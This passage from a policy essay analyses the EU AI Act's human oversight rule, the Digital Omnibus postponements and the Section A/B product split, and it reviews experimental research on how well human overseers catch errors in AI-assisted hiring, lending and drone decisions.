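Autonomy can still matter indirectly. The Commission considers how much influence the AI has over the hazard when judging whether a failure would be dangerous. AI that sets a gas burner has more influence than AI that suggests a setting to an engineer, who might notice a bad one. Removing the engineer could therefore make the AI a safety component, but only because burning gas is dangerous.

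### Section A and Section B

Lane-keeping software can be high-risk whether it only vibrates the steering wheel to warn the driver or drives the car by itself, because the warning is meant to prevent accidents and software that steers can cause them. However, the AI Act's human oversight rule doesn't apply directly to either version, because the laws on cars are listed in Section B of Annex I.

Section A now contains eleven laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. For high-risk AI in these products, the Act's duties apply alongside the product law. Section B includes the laws on cars, aircraft and trains, which have their own approval systems. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

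Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. They include the classification test, a new article on real-world testing and the articles that amend the sector laws. The duties on risk management, records, accuracy and human oversight do not apply. The high-risk classification therefore has little immediate effect on a carmaker, and any similar duties have to come through car law.

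Under Recital 27 of the Omnibus, the sector laws are expected to incorporate requirements like the Act's "in due course". The usual method is to make the Commission take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules for a sector. For example, the Omnibus added this instruction to several more articles of the EU's aviation law. The instruction leaves the Commission more freedom than a duty to copy the requirements would. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 2 August 2028 for new AI rules on machinery, but none for cars or aircraft.

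Makers of Section A products may also be excused from some of the duties. New Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including human oversight, where a Section A law already provides equivalent or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block them.

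Deciding what counts as equivalent will be difficult. Suppose a product law already requires an off switch that the user can easily reach. If the Commission treated that switch as equivalent to the Act's full oversight rule, users could stop the AI but might have no way of knowing that it had started to fail. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they would have causal power but not epistemic access.

### The new dates and the reasons for delay

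The duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply by December 2026. The European Union published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026 and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have started. The amended Article 113 sets these dates:

| How the AI is high-risk | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| By use, under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
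| As a product or safety component, under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Omnibus's recitals cite delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the technical standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note. Companies would therefore have had to comply without the documents meant to explain how.

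Many member states also missed an August 2025 deadline to designate authorities. The director general of the TIC Council, which represents testing and inspection companies, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that nobody can officially notify the bodies that would carry out independent checks until those national structures exist.

The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines, and the draft appeared more than three months late. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, this delay helped speed the Omnibus through, and more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement among negotiators over Annex I delayed an agreement that observers had expected in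 late April.

For some products, the delay will last much longer than a year. Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on the market at the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this to new units of the same type and model. If a company sells the first unit of an AI-controlled gas boiler in July 2028, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting the Act's oversight requirements. A rival that launches a similar boiler in September 2028 has to meet them from the start. How long a model stays exempt will depend largely on which software updates count as significant changes.

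### Double regulation, a gap or a missed reform

Manufacturers objected mainly to double regulation under the original arrangement. A company that already has to prove its lift or medical device safe must also document its AI, manage the AI's risks and have it assessed under a second law. The European Union accepts that the rules can overlap. Besides the power to limit duties, the Omnibus provides for joint standards and lets qualified notified bodies check the AI requirements as part of the existing product assessment. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of rules.

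In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that companies may still be waiting for standards when the new deadline arrives. Standards meant for every sector may also be of little use in some, and few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. The two missed deadlines for standards support her concern about timing. Her broader verdict seems too harsh for products, because a single assessment would remove a real burden. But she is right that this depends on having enough qualified assessors.

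Consumer and civil-society groups, by contrast, think the EU weakened the rules too much. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews (2025) that the Commission's original proposal amounted to deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by nine groups, objects that the delay lets companies sell potentially harmful systems for longer without safeguards such as human oversight. It also warns that moving machinery to Section B leaves a gap, because machinery law may cover physical safety but not how systems affect workers' pace, monitoring or ability to challenge decisions.

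AlgorithmWatch adds that terms such as "optimisation" and "automation" could hide those effects. Paragraph 1b largely addresses this for physical danger, since a dangerous system remains a safety component whatever its maker calls it. It doesn't cover a system that sets an exhausting pace of work without being physically dangerous. Annex III may cover some of these systems because they are used to manage workers, but Article 6(1) won't cover them for that reason alone.

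The complaint about double regulation is a good argument for combining the paperwork but a weak one for removing the oversight duty. Two assessments of one lift waste money if a single assessor could do both. But the Act's requirements address problems, such as unpredictable model behaviour and bias, that a traditional product-safety check may not examine.

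## What the AI Act's human oversight rule requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the human oversight rule for high-risk AI. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rule but left its wording unchanged, as the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows. Most of the rule applies to the provider, who must build a system that people can oversee. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose the people who will oversee it.

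The lift brake monitor from the previous section warns technicians about worn linings. If a maintenance company uses it on 400 lifts, the company is the deployer, its technicians are the overseers, and the firm that sells the monitor is the provider.

### Building a system that people can oversee

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The design must include suitable "human-machine interface tools", such as displays, alarms and controls. The Act doesn't define "effectively". Paragraph 1 requires only that the design make such oversight possible, so a brake monitor with a clear display and a working override could comply even if no technician ever looked at it.

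Because the oversight duty covers the period of use, a provider cannot rely only on checks before sale. But it is unclear from the wording whether somebody must watch live. For example, a brake monitor runs for years, and a technician who studies its records every month is overseeing it during that time. Whether monthly review is effective depends on how quickly a brake can wear out.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as normal use. For instance, a building owner might cancel the yearly brake inspection because the monitor seems reliable.

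Oversight matters "in particular" for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. This implies that engineers should fix what they can before overseers deal with what remains, which is a sensible order. If a brake monitor misses one worn brake in five, the provider should improve the monitor before asking technicians to catch the worn brakes it misses.

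### More attention or different safeguards

Paragraph 3 sets out two kinds of oversight measure. The provider builds the first kind into the system, where this is technically feasible. For example, the brake monitor could raise an alarm when a sensor stops responding. The provider identifies the second kind before sale and the deployer carries it out, for example by having a technician measure the lining by hand on 20 lifts a month. A provider may use either kind or both. This tempts providers to rely on instructions, because a page in the manual costs them much less than a better alarm.

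The measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A high-risk product's autonomy therefore affects how its provider must arrange oversight, though autonomy doesn't make a product high-risk. It is hard to say what "commensurate" means for a system that acts almost entirely alone.

On one reading, more autonomy requires more human attention. A person would need to closely watch a system that acts without approval, and might be assigned fewer systems to watch. The guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), tends to support this reading. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when the volume of actions is high. It cautions against letting a system act first and having a person reverse the action later, because some effects on people's rights are hard to undo.

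The guide's example of a smart insulin pump shows the limits of this approach. The AI proposes each dose, and a doctor approves or adjusts it before the patient takes it. That works for a few doses a day, but a pump that adjusted its dose every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day for each patient, or 14,400 for a doctor with 50 patients.

On the other reading, more autonomy calls for different safeguards, because people cannot usefully supervise every action. The provider might set hard limits on the dose, sound an alarm when glucose readings look wrong and have a nurse review the week's record. AESIA partly supports this reading too, stating in its guide that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding verification and governance must be.

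A draft European standard on human oversight also seems to allow for different safeguards. Its table of contents, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from Germany's standards institute, DIN, lists three categories of measure: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review afterwards. It also has headings for the "reaction timeframe" and for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. These headings suggest that the drafters don't think every autonomous system needs someone watching it live.

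The second reading is more convincing, because the first would often require attention that nobody can give. However, a provider could abuse the second reading by adding an automatic cut-off, calling it an oversight measure and leaving people out altogether. Even if the cut-off works well as a safety feature, Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system. At a minimum, somebody should learn that the cut-off has operated and be able to address the cause.

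### The five abilities of the overseer

Paragraph 4 lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". That qualification applies to all five, so a simple brake monitor doesn't need the same controls as a surgical robot.

- **Understand and monitor the system.** The technician needs to know its capacities and limits, and be able to detect anomalies. If the monitor is unreliable on brakes older than 20 years, the provider has to make that clear.
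- **Remain aware of automation bias.** After 500 correct reports of "no wear", a technician may stop looking at the brake. The Act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions, as this one does.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** A wear score of 0.7 could mean that 70% of the lining has gone, or that there is a 70% chance of a fault. The technician must be able to tell which.
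- **Reject the output.** The technician can choose not to use the monitor in a particular case, or can disregard, override or reverse what it reports.
- **Intervene or stop the system.** This can be through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

For AESIA, understanding an AI system in this sense means having explanations suited to each overseer. It doesn't require knowing how the model works internally. In the insulin example, doctors get medical detail, software technicians get technical detail, and the patient gets the kind of explanation a doctor would give at a check-up.

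The ability to remain aware of automation bias is the oddest of the five, because knowing about a bias is different from resisting it. Every technician could read a provider's warning about over-reliance on the login screen and still rely on the system as much as before. The draft standard puts awareness of automation bias and testing for it under separate headings, which suggests its drafters saw the difference.

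### Stop buttons and safe states

Some machines are easy to stop safely. If the owner of an AI-controlled gas burner presses a button that closes the gas valve, the flame goes out and the worst result is usually a cold house.

Stopping the brake monitor is less simple. If the maintenance company has given up manual inspections, switching off the monitor leaves 400 brakes unchecked, while the lifts keep running and nothing looks wrong. A safe state would have to include a replacement for the monitor, such as an automatic return to the old inspection schedule.

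Other systems can't reach a safe state quickly. A surgical robot that freezes during a cut may leave an instrument inside the patient. An insulin pump can stop briefly without much danger, but not overnight. A driverless car in the fast lane of a motorway has to find somewhere to pull over, although Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars.

AESIA's guide calls for every high-risk system to have a mechanism for "immediate deactivation" and a continuity plan so that the wider process can recover. The Act requires a halt in a safe state and doesn't use the word "immediate". The difference matters for the pump because cutting the power at once could be more dangerous than gradually switching to manual injections.

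The time that a machine needs to reach a safe state comes on top of the time that the overseer needs:

*time to notice* + *time to decide* + *time to reach a safe state* < *time until harm*

If an overseer takes 20 seconds to notice a fault and 10 to decide what to do, and the machine then needs 60 seconds to reach a safe state, the whole process takes 90 seconds. If the fault can injure someone after 60 seconds, a stop button cannot prevent the injury, even if the overseer is perfectly attentive. A faster button wouldn't help. The provider would have to detect the fault automatically, shorten the route to a safe state or slow the machine down.

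The Act requires that the overseer be able to "intervene in the operation" of the system "or" interrupt it, so being able to slow a machine or take over one of its functions could be enough. That seems reasonable where a full stop would be dangerous. It would be a poor reading if it let a provider sell a dangerous machine that nobody could control, because the oversight would not meet the basic requirement of being effective.

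### Two people for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who defers to the first will catch fewer mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 1%. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and accepts it without checking half the time, the figure rises to 5.5%. The draft standard has headings on the independence of reviewers and on technical means of blocking matches that nobody has reviewed.

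The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the extra check where an error would do the most damage. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

### The deployer's duty to assign people

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. At the maintenance company, that means a technician who knows about brakes, has learned this monitor's weaknesses, and is allowed to take a lift out of service without a sales manager's approval.

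Article 26 supports this duty with other requirements. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, carry out the oversight measures, check that input data is suitable and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. The provider's duty concerns what overseers can do, while the deployer has to assign a suitable person to the role.

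In the Next Web column *AI's human in the loop means you*, Victoria McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies who the human in the loop is or how to enforce the requirement. The law can reasonably leave the choice of person to the employer, who knows its staff. The complaint is stronger on the details, because Article 26(2) sets no minimum hours of training and no maximum number of systems per overseer. A company could therefore assign all 400 lifts to one technician and argue that this is enough.

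The two articles cover the conditions of effective oversight set out by Sterz and colleagues very unevenly:

| Legal requirement | Condition that it mainly supports |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, and some self-control |
| Interpret the output | Epistemic access |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Causal power |
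| Intervene or stop | Causal power |
| Competence and training | Epistemic access, and some self-control |
| Authority and support | Causal power, and some self-control |

The law barely addresses fitting intentions, meaning the overseer's wish to reduce the risk. A technician with full authority to stop a lift may still leave it running because each shutdown reduces the team's bonus. McClune argues that the systems which require a person to override them also penalise that person. One of her examples is a report that several contractors paid by OpenAI to grade AI answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. They were helping to train a model rather than supervising a high-risk product, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how people can stop checking carefully when the volume is high.

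A law can't make an employee care about lift passengers, but it could stop employers from punishing justified overrides. Article 26(2) might already do this indirectly, because an employee who loses pay for every intervention arguably doesn't have real authority to intervene, but an explicit rule would be clearer. The Act also does little to protect self-control. Neither article limits shift length or workload, although the draft standard has a heading called "Overload and conflict".

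### When the overseer is a private user

These duties on deployers do not apply to a family that uses an AI-controlled gas boiler at home, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Nobody has to assign or train someone to oversee the boiler, so if something goes wrong at night, the overseer may be a sleeping parent or a twelve-year-old.

The exclusion makes sense, since few people would want a regulator to fine a family for failing to train a grandparent. But the Act doesn't clearly give the duties the family is excused from to anyone else. Article 14(4) describes how the provider must supply the system "to the deployer", and is written as though someone has assigned oversight to particular people. A boiler in a private home has no deployer, and no one has been assigned to oversee it.

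Paragraph 1 contains no such limit, so the provider must still design the boiler so that people can oversee it effectively. This probably means the provider has to build in all the measures that matter, since there is no deployer to carry any out. Those would be an alarm that an untrained person understands and an automatic shut-off for faults that develop while everyone is asleep. A provider could argue that paragraph 4 doesn't apply to private users and that a good instruction manual is enough. The rule has not begun to apply, so no court has settled the point.

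In some cases there is a professional between the provider and the user. AESIA's insulin example includes a plan to train both patients and medical staff, and procedures for handling alerts that patients raise. A landlord who installs AI-controlled boilers in rented flats may also be a deployer, but cannot make tenants monitor them. A family that buys a boiler for its own home may get only a short explanation from the installer.

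### The unfinished standard

Providers have to show that a system meets Article 14 before they sell it, and the easiest way would be to follow a harmonised standard. The European Commission explains in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry that a system that follows one is presumed to comply only once the Commission has assessed the finished standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

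The standard for human oversight has not reached that stage. Older documents, including AESIA's guide, call it prEN 18229-1, a draft that combined logging, transparency and human oversight. The drafters have since split it. According to DIN, Part 1 now covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. DIN published the English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

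According to DIN, the new draft applies to every sector and mainly addresses organisations that put AI on the market or into service. It is therefore more likely to help providers than the technicians who oversee the AI. Its headings suggest a more detailed rule than Article 14. For example, one section covers the conditions for leaving measures to deployers and the limits on the remaining risk, which could restrain providers who would rather write instructions than improve the product.

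An international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists 16 February 2026 as the end of the guide's comment period. As international guidance, it wouldn't by itself create the legal presumption that a European harmonised standard does.

### Who writes the standard

How the standard defines effective oversight will affect what companies have to spend, so it matters who drafts it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting. It wanted the EU to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, and to make consultants disclose their clients. When the group asked the Commission for the affiliations in 2025, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them.

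The Commission describes standard-setting as a private, "market driven and consensus-based" activity. In its reply to the inquiry, it says that seven of its officials attend the AI committee as observers and advisers but do not draft the standards. It can refuse to endorse a finished standard that doesn't meet the Act's requirements, and it organised a review of all the drafts in February 2025. These checks give the public some protection against a very weak standard, but outsiders have little chance to see why the drafters chose one test of oversight over another.

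In a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman said that the EU's highest court had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). But two days later the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards are drafted, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

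Openness is especially important here because the AI Act uses harmonised standards to certify respect for fundamental rights, which *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes the EU had never done before. How long a reviewer should spend on a job applicant's file, for example, is partly a question of fairness, which engineers have no special authority to answer.

### Checklists and tests with real overseers

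Until the standard is ready, companies can use guidance such as AESIA's, which has no legal force. The agency developed its guide during a Spanish pilot of the Act. The guide lists 32 documents that providers and deployers might prepare, such as user manuals and descriptions of how to interrupt the system. It also recommends recording what the AI proposed and what the person finally did, which would let an auditor see how often overseers disagree with the system.

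The guide's most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In the insulin example, the AI proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the mistake and enter the right dose. The guide limits this mode to test environments because a deliberate error on a live system could hurt a patient. Deployers would use it before launch and in training.

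Langer and colleagues discuss the choice between checklists and such tests in their 2025 position paper on compliance. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An auditor can check these items in an afternoon. But a company could satisfy the checklist with an overseer who never notices an error, so it might establish compliance without effective oversight. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its choice was the best available.

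Work on putting the Act into practice has so far relied heavily on the checklist approach. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translated the Act's requirements into specific checks. They labelled each check a "control", which examines processes and safeguards, or a "test", which measures behaviour. All seven checks for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over or that the system keeps logs. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests, so an assessor using this scheme would stress-test the software but not the person supervising it.

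Testing reviewers takes a lot of time. As a rough calculation, suppose the pass mark is catching 80% of planted errors. With only 10 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 60% on average would still pass about one time in six by luck. With 50, that chance falls well below 1%. But if errors make up 2% of outputs, as they might in real use, the reviewer has to check 2,500 outputs to see 50 errors. At 15 seconds each, that takes more than ten hours.

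Planting errors more often would shorten the test but make it less realistic, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A reviewer who passes a test in which a quarter of the outputs are wrong may do much worse at work, where errors are rarer. Langer and colleagues add that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that small firms may lack the expertise to run such studies.

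They suggest combining the approaches, for example by testing overseers when a checklist gives no clear answer. It would make more sense to choose between them based on how much harm a missed error could do. A checklist is enough to confirm that a stop button exists and that the technician is allowed to use it. Where a missed error could kill someone, the provider should also have to show that people like the intended overseers can catch it in time.

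Langer and colleagues do not say how often companies should repeat the tests. A new version of the brake monitor might make fewer but stranger mistakes, and technicians who had learned to spot the old ones could miss them. A provider that updates its software every month could hardly run a ten-hour test each time, so it would need a way to identify the updates that change what overseers have to look for.

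## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

The AI Act's oversight rule is based on the assumption that a suitable person, given good information and a way to intervene, will catch an AI system's errors. Some of the most direct tests concern hiring and lending, where researchers can change the AI's advice and see whether the overseer's choices change too. The results are discouraging. In one large experiment, overseers ignored the AI's good advice about as often as its bad advice, whereas critics of oversight usually predict that people will follow the AI blindly.

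### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment in 2023 with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes its design.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. As a stand-in for a job, each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 units of play money, which had a small cash value. The loan grew to 300 units, and the applicant decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how well every applicant had worked and how much each had repaid, which a real recruiter or lender can't know in advance.

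They then trained AI models to predict these results. A "fair" version used only age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version was about 85% accurate, compared with 92% for the generic one.

Finally, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic it used. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with AI which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

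Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss would. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Most would have earned more by simply doing what either model recommended:

| Group | Average result of the applicants they chose | Average result of the applicants the AI recommended |
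|---|---|---|
| Bankers without AI (units repaid) | 109.1 | – |
| Bankers with the fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Bankers with the generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Recruiters without AI (sums completed) | 59.1 | – |
| Recruiters with the fair model | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Recruiters with the generic model | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and AI advice didn't improve their results. The table may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

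Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they chose Italians less often than without AI. The team's accounts differ on how the generic model affected gender bias. A shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the bias against men turned into a bias against women. The longer report's detailed results show a smaller gender bias overall, with the reversal appearing among male professionals.

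On either account, the generic model influenced people despite the warning about it. The average gender result can also mislead, because the professionals leaned towards women and the model towards men, so the two biases partly cancelled out. An auditor who looked only at the share of women chosen might have concluded that the oversight was working.

The professionals had little insight into their own behaviour. Despite the warning, those given the generic model rated it as fair as the others rated the fair model. Professionals who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. This weakens any audit that relies on overseers' own accounts of how they use a system.

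Interviews with 13 of the participants revealed some of the reasons. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put its interests first when those conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the participants lacked epistemic access, and their intentions did not entirely fit the job of preventing discrimination.

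The experiment is good evidence that putting a professional next to a biased system doesn't remove the bias, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of oversight. The professionals were making choices with advice in front of them, rather than checking finished decisions for mistakes. They also had only six facts about each applicant and never met any of them, whereas a technician checking a lift brake can inspect the brake itself.

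### Why attention fails

Gaudeul and colleagues describe their findings as algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. For products that run for months or years, the more familiar worry is over-reliance. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on over-reliance in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explain it mainly in terms of attention.

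Complacency, in their account, arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. For example, a plant operator may have to answer the phone, write up a log and watch an automatic valve. The valve seems to work without help, so the operator attends to the phone and the log and looks at the valve less and less. This is a sensible way to divide attention while the valve works, but the operator may not notice when it sticks.

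High reliability makes the problem worse. Suppose each check takes one minute. If 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer comes across an error about every 50 minutes. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, that takes nearly 17 hours. During those hours, a careless reviewer sees the same correct outputs as a careful one, and so has no sign that they should look harder.

Automation bias is closely related and produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, like a technician who doesn't check a worn brake because the monitor shows no wear. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, like a technician who replaces a good brake lining because the monitor shows that it's worn.

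Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

Overseers also lose skill when they stop doing the work themselves. A technician who has measured a thousand brake linings by hand can spot an odd reading, but a successor who has only read the monitor's reports may not be able to. In their study of people checking an AI's marking, Faas and colleagues list this loss of skill among the known side effects of automation, along with a weaker grasp of what is going on. The loss builds up over years, so an hour-long experiment will miss it.

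Whether people trust machines too much or ignore them may depend on the conditions they work in. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only one task, made only 12 choices and never found out whether the AI had been right, so they had no chance to become complacent. People who use a reliable product every day while doing other things could become complacent, so the experiment probably understates how much they would come to rely on it.

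The two failures also need different remedies. Urging overseers to be more sceptical might help the complacent technician, but it would have made the bankers even worse at using the fair model. The AI Act's oversight rule mentions only automation bias, so a provider who took it literally could train people to distrust a system they already ignore too often.

Where fairness is at stake, it can be hard to establish that an overseer was biased. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that, in hiring, it is unclear whether the employer's overseer has to accept the software provider's idea of fairness. The Joint Research Centre could measure performance only because the applicants had already completed the arithmetic tasks.

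### Responsibility without a real choice

Sometimes an overseer is paying attention but the system leaves them almost nothing to decide. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 274 people recruited online, most of whom presumably had little experience with drones. Participants watched videos of ten simulated delivery flights. Each time something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, a sound signalled that they had to take over. The screen then listed six possible actions, and they had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

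One group could choose from all six actions. For the other groups, an AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always among those left, so people with one option only had to accept it to be right. They made better and faster decisions than everyone else. Surprisingly, people with four or two options did not do significantly better than those with all six.

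The researchers rigged the tenth flight so that every action led to a crash, even though some looked plausible. They then asked participants how responsible they felt for it. People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. There was no difference between the groups with two, four and six options.

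Although the one-option group disclaimed responsibility, it held the developer about as responsible as the other groups did. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible the groups held the AI, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six. If a company ran a real drone service this way, the person at the screen might feel that a crash was someone else's fault even though no one else felt responsible for it.

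Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But performance improved only when no meaningful choice remained, and they ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases. Participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them all wouldn't have saved the drone.

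Nobody could have prevented the crash in the rigged flight, yet people who had picked from several useless actions felt more responsible for it than people who had only one. Having several options can apparently make someone feel responsible for an accident they had no power to stop. The evidence is limited, since crashes in earlier flights may have affected the answers and nothing real was at stake. The study also measured how responsible people felt, and an employer or a court might assign blame differently.

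### Green's case against relying on overseers

The best-known argument against oversight rules comes from Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. The argument has four steps, some better supported by evidence than others.

It starts from the claim that these policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, an assumption policymakers have not tested. This claim applies less well to the AI Act than to a rule that merely requires a human decision-maker, because the Act uses oversight mainly as a backstop to its other requirements.

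Green then argues that people cannot do what the policies require of them. The Joint Research Centre's later experiment supports this for hiring and lending. Time pressure adds to the problem in ordinary software. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), which discusses automated bans of Gmail accounts, quotes Green's observation that overseers "are on a tight schedule". But Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite studies in which operators did identify a system's errors, so "cannot" is too strong. It would be safer to say that people often fail and that nobody should assume success without evidence, which is enough for the rest of Green's argument.

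The next claim in the argument is that the rules create a false sense of security. Suppose a city would never let an algorithm with a known error rate cut off welfare payments by itself, but approves it once a caseworker has to sign each decision. If the caseworker misses most of the errors, the city has adopted the system it thought was unacceptable. This claim is plausible, but experiments on overseers don't test it, because it concerns the officials who approve the system. A proper test would have officials judge the same algorithm with and without a human reviewer.

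Finally, Green argues that oversight lets vendors and agencies escape accountability. The vendor can say its product only gave advice, and the agency can point to the employee who signed off. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the employee takes the blame, which protects the system and its owners. The drone study gives the idea some indirect support, since participants with useless options still accepted responsibility, but the study doesn't show how often real organisations shift the blame.

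Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. In the welfare example, the city would have to show that caseworkers with a normal caseload can catch the algorithm's errors. If it couldn't show this, it could not use the caseworkers as its safeguard. Green does not want governments simply to remove the human reviewers and let the algorithms run alone.

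This was a proposal for governments, and democratic approval makes more sense for a welfare office than for a gas boiler. The demand for evidence is easier to apply to products, since makers could meet it by testing real overseers. But a test before adoption would miss the overseers' slow loss of skill, so someone would have to repeat it after the product had been in use for a while.

### Better tools, better jobs and institutional distrust

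If overseers fail because their tools and jobs are bad, the obvious reply to Green is to improve those tools and jobs. Of the replies considered here, changing how a system presents its output has the clearest experimental support, though only for certain tasks.

Sterz and colleagues describe a method based on conformal prediction, in which the AI gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The designers fix the probability that the set contains the right answer, say 95%. For example, if an AI that identifies plants from photographs gives a set with only one species, the system accepts that answer automatically, but if the set contains three, a person chooses among them. In some experiments, people and AI together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set.

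The method directs human attention to cases where the AI is uncertain, which partly addresses the problem Parasuraman and Manzey describe. But it improves accuracy by limiting what the overseer can do. With a 95% guarantee, the right species will be missing from about 50 sets in 1,000, and a person who can't choose outside the set can't correct any of those. Nobody reviews the sets that contain only one answer, so the AI's confident mistakes go uncorrected. The benefit also depends on the task, since participants in the drone study did not do significantly better with a shorter list.

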